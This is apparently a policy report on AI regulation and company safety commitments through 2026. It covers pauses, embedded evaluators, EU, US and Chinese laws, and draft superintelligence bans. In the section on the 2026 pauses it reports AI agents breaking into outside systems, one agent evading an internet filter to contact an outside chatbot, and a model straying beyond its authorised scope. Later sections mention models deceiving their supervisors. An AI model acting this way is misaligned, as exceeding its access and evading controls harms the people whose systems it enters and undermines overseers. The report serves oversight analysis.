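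Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answered that the company was giving up hard commitments and relying on arguments it found reasonable, after already changing earlier requirements when they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a broken promise attracts more scrutiny than a report that admits to high risk and justifies the release anyway. They also said that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. On balance they still preferred the change, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and thought an honest policy was better than a commitment it wouldn't keep.

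The timing supports the critics. Under the old rules, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue goals of their own. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, AI that compresses two years of progress into one, and dropped the requirement for a written explanation.

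Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for about a year, so the February result probably did not prompt it. The new risk reports may also cover much of the same ground. Even so, Anthropic withdrew the promise just as it was becoming burdensome to keep, so the promise did not prove durable. The change is also hard to reconcile with the promise the company made in Seoul.

### The pauses of 2026

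In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. An OpenAI agent later evaded limits on its internet access. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

OpenAI acted first. On 7 August, according to Reuters, it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, and it suspended internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. On 31 August, Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September.

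| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | Preparations for GPT-6 Astra, which began to reach customers on 3 September | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and the riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Other development, with a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September | Several weeks |
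| OpenAI, September | Remaining training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Work on less capable models | No end date announced |

The August pauses were much shorter than the six months requested in 2023, and both companies released new models within days of announcing or lifting restrictions. The September pause was more disruptive. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

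Reports differ on what prompted the September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that got around an internet filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, but did not name any outside body that had to agree.

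Outsiders had few ways to check any of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated one of the break-ins and published a report on 26 August, but finding out why agents attacked a website does not confirm that a training run has stopped. When the pauses began, neither company had given outside evaluators continuous access to its internal systems.

### Evaluators inside the companies

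Some staff at AI companies also called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which it could do without anyone else's agreement. Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would make the same commitment.

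The case for admitting evaluators rests partly on the timing of the summer's incidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the incidents, which arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic carried out its pledge fairly quickly. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff got company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but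 cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction if it does not reveal the hidden text.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets, and that both choose their own evaluators. A company could therefore pass over a strict evaluator rather than censor its findings.

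OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI will choose which employees the team may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. When the team cannot independently establish something an employee has said, it may publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it, but Apollo may report that OpenAI declined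 to do so.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. It takes no payment from OpenAI and will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about.

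Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that OpenAI has chosen good evaluators but has not kept Altman's promise. He is right about the access, at least for Transluce. OpenAI may still keep the promise, since it and Transluce intend to arrange broader access in early 2027.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

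The Accord fits on a single page, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, for example to stop them from hacking. An internal team and an independent outside auditor each check that the monitoring works, and a board committee reviews the results and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

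The Accord's signatories did not promise to pause, even conditionally. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It also doesn't appear to cover the rest of the industry or individual researchers, such as a doctoral student with eight chips. If a statute required audits, a company that refused one could at least be penalized.

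The Accord's main deadlines had not yet arrived by 4 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies met with officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the Accord, but Transluce's six weeks were not due to start until early December, so they will run into January.

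### What caused the pauses

The incidents are the most likely cause of the pauses. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and in April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. When it paused some work that summer, its policy no longer required it to. The August pauses also came before Amodei's essay and the Accord, so neither could have caused them.

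OpenAI's safety framework may have had some influence. The April 2025 version required the company to halt development of a model at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra when it could no longer rule that level out. But less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had discovered that its agents were probably behind a break-in, which would have given managers good reason to tighten controls even without a written policy. The framework could still have helped by giving staff the tests and the authority to act quickly.

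Legal risk gave the companies another motive, since the owner of a system that breaks into other people's computers may be liable for the damage. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed an investigation of AI companies on 30 September. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The investigation and the lawsuit became public after the pauses had begun, so they cannot have prompted the pauses directly, though company lawyers could have anticipated them. Public pressure more plausibly influenced the September pause, which followed weeks of press coverage and the opening of a Senate inquiry.

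None of the companies has published the internal discussions that would show how much each motive mattered. Their later conduct suggests that the promises affected their openness more than their pace. METR got its desks at Anthropic within five weeks of Amodei's pledge, and Anthropic had given no outside evaluator such access before then. No company has yet announced a long halt because a test result, rather than an accident, triggered its promise to stop.

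## What AI laws now in force say about research

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because no law required it. By 4 December 2026, the European Union, California and China all had binding rules that covered some AI development, and New York and Illinois had passed laws that take effect in January 2027. None of these laws forbids an attempt to build AGI or requires a licence for one. Each applies to the kinds of AI it describes, which outside China are mostly very large models that companies sell or put to use.

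### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). Article 2(8) more broadly excludes research, testing and development on any model, including commercial ones, until the developer puts the model on the market or into service. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt. *Recital 25* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's explanatory text, gives the reason for the exemptions as respecting freedom of science and not undermining research. Under the recital, researchers should also follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but a court can't enforce a recital on its own.

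It is unclear whether the exemptions would still apply if a company built AGI and used it internally long before selling it. Under the Act, "putting into service" includes a developer's own use of a system. But another recital suggests that a model is not on the market if a company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A company and a regulator could disagree about whether this description covers an unreleased model that writes the code for the company's next commercial model.

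Once a general-purpose model is on the EU market, its developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its abilities are comparable.

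A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that a model will pass it. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the deadline can fall before training ends. This is somewhat at odds with the exemption for work before release, and Commission officials have described the Act's reach differently. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that the rules cover a model's life cycle, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. But an unnamed official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official thought had happened when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

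The official's reading gives companies a reason to contain their experiments, but it lets the Commission act only after containment fails. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, and Punto Informatico says the official's broader reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

#### The code of practice

The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they meet the same legal duties. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

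That chapter comes closer to restricting research than the Act does. Signatories agree to continue developing a model with systemic risk only if they judge the risks acceptable. The company makes the first judgement and sets its own criteria for "acceptable", much as it does in a voluntary safety policy, but the Commission can ask for the reasoning and consider whether it satisfies the law. This makes the code harder to ignore than the Seoul promise, which no regulator enforced.

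#### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models and restrict access to the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and transparency and went to more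 than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests for information. In the article, Virkkunen says that a company that believes its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market. She does not say the company should stop building it, and the Act gives her little power to make it stop. By early December the Commission had not publicly fined a developer of a general-purpose model or ordered one to withdraw a model.

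The EU bans some kinds of AI that it considers unacceptable, but these bans also apply to products and uses rather than to research. The newest took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), nobody may sell such a system, put it into service or use it in the EU, and a company that does can be fined up to 7% of its turnover. This maximum is higher than the one for unsafe frontier models.

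### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who starts training such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

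A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk and responds to the results. Catastrophic risk means a material risk that a single incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from control. The developer must also report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from using its models internally. This reporting duty covers unreleased models more clearly than the European rules do.

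SB 53 makes a developer's own framework enforceable. If the developer breaks it, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the framework doesn't need the state's approval, and the developer can weaken it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that promised in its framework to pause training could therefore be fined for continuing, unless it removed the promise first. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

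New York's RAISE Act has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of the 15 days California normally allows. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill the legislature first passed would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law contains no such ban.

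Under the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and some people to contact, but includes nothing about what the model can do. Officials have no power under the text to reject a statement because the research seems dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The clause works more like a company register than a licence, although a legislature could build a licensing system on it.

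New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI (New York State Senate, *Section 1426*, 2026). The exemption makes little difference at present because few if any universities could afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From 2028 a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law and its own framework. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that few firms may qualify, since financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety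 and safety researchers may lack auditing experience.

The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may make her read them on its premises and restrict her notes. She then reports any serious departures from the requirements, and the developer publishes a redacted version of her report. Her terms are better than those of several evaluators inside OpenAI, because a statute guarantees them. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires her to check whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

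In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty for most violations is $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. A company with yearly revenue of $2 billion takes in $1 million in about four and a half hours. Its maximum European fine would be $60 million. In the race models described earlier, penalties as small as those in New York and Illinois deter a developer only if it would gain very little by cheating.

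### Executive Order 14409

No federal statute in the United States requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases an AI model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to models with strong hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models.

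The order declines to authorise licensing but does not ban it. Officials therefore cannot use the order as the basis for a licence, but Congress could still create one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out.

In June 2026 the administration nevertheless applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that advocates regulation. It calls the resulting system "de facto licensing". The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model. Existing export powers therefore let the government control access to a finished model faster than any of the new AI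 laws would. Anthropic released a newer version of Fable that September.

### China

China is the only one of the three to require approval for some AI research before it begins. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures on ethics review, which took effect on 1 December 2023. The measures apply to research that involves people, their personal data or animals, and to other work that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment or public order. Universities, institutes and companies whose AI work involves sensitive areas must set up a review committee.

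A researcher submits a plan, and the committee normally decides within 30 days whether to approve it, ask for changes or reject it. For AI research, the committee considers matters such as how the researchers handle data and whether their algorithms are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable.

Some projects then need a second review by outside experts. The measures list seven kinds, and three of them involve AI or closely related technology:

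- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The outside experts also have about 30 days, but a project can skip the second review if it already needs government approval that takes ethics into account. The committee must check on an approved project at least every six months. The measures set no fines of their own and refer offenders to their employers and to authorities acting under other laws.

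The list may address a government's worries about public order better than worries about losing control of AI, because it describes social and physical effects and does not mention general intelligence, self-improvement or training compute. A language model used by millions of people probably counts as able to guide opinion, so a company developing one may need the second review. A project to make models better at inventing new training methods might not need it, although it could bring AGI closer.

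China's other rules place few limits on research. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt companies and institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting research into AI theory and algorithms and to improving ethics rules. In August 2025, the industry ministry and other bodies released draft ethics measures specific to AI for comment, which kept the two-stage review.

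It is hard to tell how strictly the 2023 measures are applied, because institutions don't have to publish refusals. They register their committees and listed projects on a government platform and submit yearly reports. No committee is publicly known to have stopped a general-purpose AI project. Committee members who work for the applicant may hesitate to refuse a project their employer considers important.

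### Where each law draws the line

| | What brings a project under the rule | Earliest duty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model for the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, and revenue above $500 million for most duties | A published safety framework | $1 million per violation |
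| New York, from January 2027 | The same | A disclosure statement and a framework | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | The same | A disclosure statement, with a framework and an audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's ethics measures | Personal data or ethical risk, with a second review for listed activities | Approval by a committee | Depends on other laws |

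A compute threshold is attractive in law because a developer can work out before training whether it will apply. Total compute is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the length of the run in seconds. An outsider who knows how many chips a company has can make a fair estimate. The history of biological weapons showed that intentions are much harder to check.

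The 10²⁶ threshold comes from President Biden's since-revoked executive order of October 2023, which told companies to inform the government about training runs above that size. California adopted the threshold and other states followed. From January 2027, a Californian department must recommend each year whether to update the definition. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the definition covers them and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Annual review is sensible because better training methods make any fixed threshold less useful over time, but only the legislature can change the definition.

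The revenue test spares small companies, but it also leaves out laboratories that plan to sell nothing until they have built a superintelligence, and these matter a lot for AGI. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, announced in 2024 that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. A laboratory with that plan could raise billions from investors and train very large models without $500 million in revenue. In California it would have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but would not need a safety framework. The EU's market test has a similar gap, since the laboratory would have nothing on the market until it had finished.

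### One training run and one small experiment

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a language model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The run uses about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, passing the European threshold on the third day and the American one on the 29th.

The company knows before training starts that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, so if it plans to sell the model in Europe, it should notify the Commission within two weeks. It doesn't have to wait for an answer, but it must assess and reduce the risks before release. If it keeps the model in the laboratory purely for experiments, it can probably rely on the research exemption.

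In California the company needs a published framework but no approval for the run. Its duties begin when training starts, not on the 29th day, because the law counts the compute a developer intends to use. From January 2027 the company must also have a disclosure statement on file if it develops the model in New York or Illinois. In China the company's own committee would probably have to approve the project first, and outside experts might also review it. These steps could delay the start by a month or two.

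European and American AI laws place no duty on a doctoral student who tests a more efficient training method on eight chips. She would need about 99 years to reach 10²⁵ operations and 990 years to reach 10²⁶. The European Commission's guidance generally treats a model as general-purpose only above 10²³ operations, which would take her about a year, so she could publish her trained model without becoming subject to the rules for general-purpose models.

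In China she might have to ask her university's committee, particularly if her training text contains personal information. Her experiment isn't on the list of activities that need a second review. The committee would look at her data and the likely harm from her project, but would have little reason to ask whether the method makes larger models more capable.

If the method works, the company could use it to get a better model from its next run without taking on any new duties.

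### Whether the laws have changed research

There is no good evidence yet that any of these laws has stopped or redirected AGI research. Developers' compliance with SB 53 is only weak evidence of an effect, because California's legislature acknowledged in the statute that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The law may keep them from dropping these frameworks or lead a new developer to adopt one, but a published framework doesn't show that a company changed an experiment.

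SB 53's incident reports may not reveal much either. An escape from control or a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which requires dozens of casualties or $1 billion of damage. The break-ins of summer 2026 probably did not meet these criteria. They might still count if a model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke such deception. California's first summary of incidents is due by January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

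European enforcement overlapped with the companies' pauses, which makes it harder to tell whether enforcement caused them. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, and OpenAI announced its first training pause on 18 August. The AI Office had not yet sent any questions, so they did not cause that pause. The prospect of a fine might have encouraged it, but the attack on Hugging Face is a more likely cause.

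Researchers could test whether a threshold deters developers by checking whether an unusual number of training runs stop just below it. Firms in some countries similarly stay just under the number of employees at which labour laws become stricter. Ten runs at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and only one at 1.1 × 10²⁶, for example, would suggest that companies were avoiding the American rules. That would show only that they had made models smaller, and they might have used better algorithms to make up the difference. Outsiders would need to know which projects China's review committees refused, and whether the researchers then did the same work elsewhere, to learn whether those reviews matter.

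## The draft bans on superintelligence and the case against them

European and American laws use compute thresholds to determine which developers must test their models and file documents. Draft bans on superintelligence use similar thresholds to determine which training runs to prohibit. No government has enacted such a ban, according to *Superintelligence ban*, a Wikipedia article copied to Kris Yotam's wiki. The evidence therefore consists of the drafts, some estimates and a good deal of opinion.

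### The statement of October 2025

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, among the statement's supporters. According to a headline cited on Kris Yotam's wiki, Prince Harry, the musician will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, also signed.

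Under the statement's conditions, the ban would stay in place while scientists disagree. The AI laws now in force put the burden on officials instead, since a developer may train any system unless a rule gives an official grounds to object.

The statement leaves out most of what a law needs, such as who enforces the ban and the penalty for breaking it. Two longer texts, a draft treaty and a bill in the US Congress, fill these gaps in different ways. Alex Sobel, a British MP, also put forward a bill in September 2026, but British bills from individual members seldom pass without the government's support.

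### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. The drafters kept the council small so that it could change the agreement's terms quickly. They expect most other countries to join once they understand the risks. The coalition would offer access to AI infrastructure as an inducement and impose economic sanctions on countries that refused.

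The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. It is also below the compute used to train some models that anyone can already download. The drafters estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The treaty would let people keep using such models but prohibit training new ones with that much compute.

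Any site with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be a monitored facility. The doctoral student could therefore keep her eight chips at the university. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and almost five years to reach the upper one.

Her research topic is a bigger problem. Article VIII restricts research because limits on compute become less effective as methods improve. The drafters cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ operations today.

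The restrictions cover research that advances frontier AI and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. A cheaper way to train language models, like the student's, is almost exactly what the drafters want to stop. The restrictions could later extend to methods unlike today's neural networks if those seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The drafters want explicit exceptions for work on safe, specific applications, such as self-driving cars.

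In the middle band, inspectors would check that each run uses only approved methods, for example from a published list. An unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that somebody had done restricted research. This part of the treaty is a very strict form of regulation by description, because a method is forbidden until it appears on the list. It also sets the rules for mid-sized work that Parson and Keith's proposal on climate engineering left for later.

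The treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. World leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are more specific than those in the 2025 statement, though the drafters leave the details open.

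### The American bill

Sanders and Casar's first summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, released on 3 September 2026, covered AGI as well as superintelligence. They narrowed the definition before formally introducing the bill. Their press release of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Under this part of the definition, a system that only matched people would no longer count as superintelligence.

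A system also counts as superintelligence if it can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would bar anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. Unlike the prohibition in the 2025 statement, this ban is permanent, and even a scientific consensus would not lift it unless Congress changed the law.

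The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Reports differ on how the bill treats these characteristics. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that have them, Tom's Guide describes restrictions, and Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters to companies because some current models already have at least one of these abilities.

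Development of advanced AI would pause at once. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that "advanced AI" generally means systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet public. If the final text contained no exception for repairs, a company could not retrain a released model to fix a dangerous fault.

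The pause would have no fixed end date. It would last until the department was fully staffed and had set its rules, so a Senate that refused to confirm its leaders, or a Congress that gave it too little money, could prolong the pause indefinitely. Something similar happened in fertility research. Federal funding required approval from a review board, and when the board closed, that requirement became a ban on funding that lasted more than a decade.

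After the pause, the bill would require any company that built or sold advanced AI to have a charter from the department, Stan reports. The company would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release, according to Roll Call. The department could inspect models and order dangerous ones to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. A company could therefore continue to develop frontier AI under licence, as long as it did not build superintelligence or break the rules on precursors.

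The penalties are much heavier than those in any of the AI laws now in force. Company decision-makers, and individuals outside a company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for certain reckless breaches. Others could lose the right to work in the AI industry for ten years. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty", and Tom's Guide reports that a company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets. Prison deters executives in a way that fines cannot, because a rich employer can pay an executive's fine.

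| | Draft treaty | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it prohibits | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that advances towards superintelligence | Superintelligence, defined by what it can do |
| What it pauses | Nothing separately, since the whole treaty is a long halt | Work on systems above 10²⁵ operations |
| What needs approval | Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advanced AI, once the pause ends |
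| What it leaves free | Existing models, small runs and specific applications, if they involve no restricted research | Most systems below 10²⁵ operations |
| Penalties | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | Prison, exclusion from the industry, loss of charter and assets |
| When it ends | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | The pause ends when the department is ready, while the ban is permanent |

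The published summaries of the bill mention no equivalent of Article VIII, so the student could continue. Without one, if the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, the department would have to lower its threshold from 10²⁵ to about 4 × 10²² operations within five years to keep covering systems of the same ability. Eight chips could reach the lower threshold in five months. The department would have to regulate small university projects or let the pause and the licences cover less and less of the dangerous work.

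### The bill after the elections

Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Standard reports that the Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

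The elections of November 2026 improved those odds by giving Democrats a majority. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the new congressional majorities as historic and committed to federal action on AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day. But many ordinary regulations would also count as action on AI. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* says it is unclear whether more moderate members will support the bill.

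Both versions lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters will have to reintroduce them under new numbers and start again in committee. President Trump, who opposes such controls, could veto any bill that passes, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

### Can anyone define superintelligence in advance?

Critics object that a legislature cannot ban something when nobody knows what it will look like. The American definition, for example, compares AI with "human" performance across "most" domains, so the result depends on which people and which domains officials choose. If the department tested a model in 20 domains and it beat the typical adult in 11, it would count as superintelligent. If officials had chosen a somewhat different 20, the same model might have won in only nine, and its developers would have committed no crime.

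The second part of the definition is closer to what people fear, but harder to test. Whether a system could disempower humanity depends on both the system and the world's defences against it. A model that could take over poorly protected power grids might be unable to do so a year later, once engineers had secured them. Officials also could not safely test the whole ability, and they could test a system only after somebody had built it.

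The precursor characteristics partly solve this problem, because evaluators can look for them in weaker systems, but they may cover too many systems. The treaty's drafters point out that current models, especially those that reason at length before they answer, sometimes lie to their users. If that counts as a capacity to deceive humans, the characteristic already applies to products on sale. A narrower definition, such as sustained deception of the people who supervise a model, would be more useful but need much better tests.

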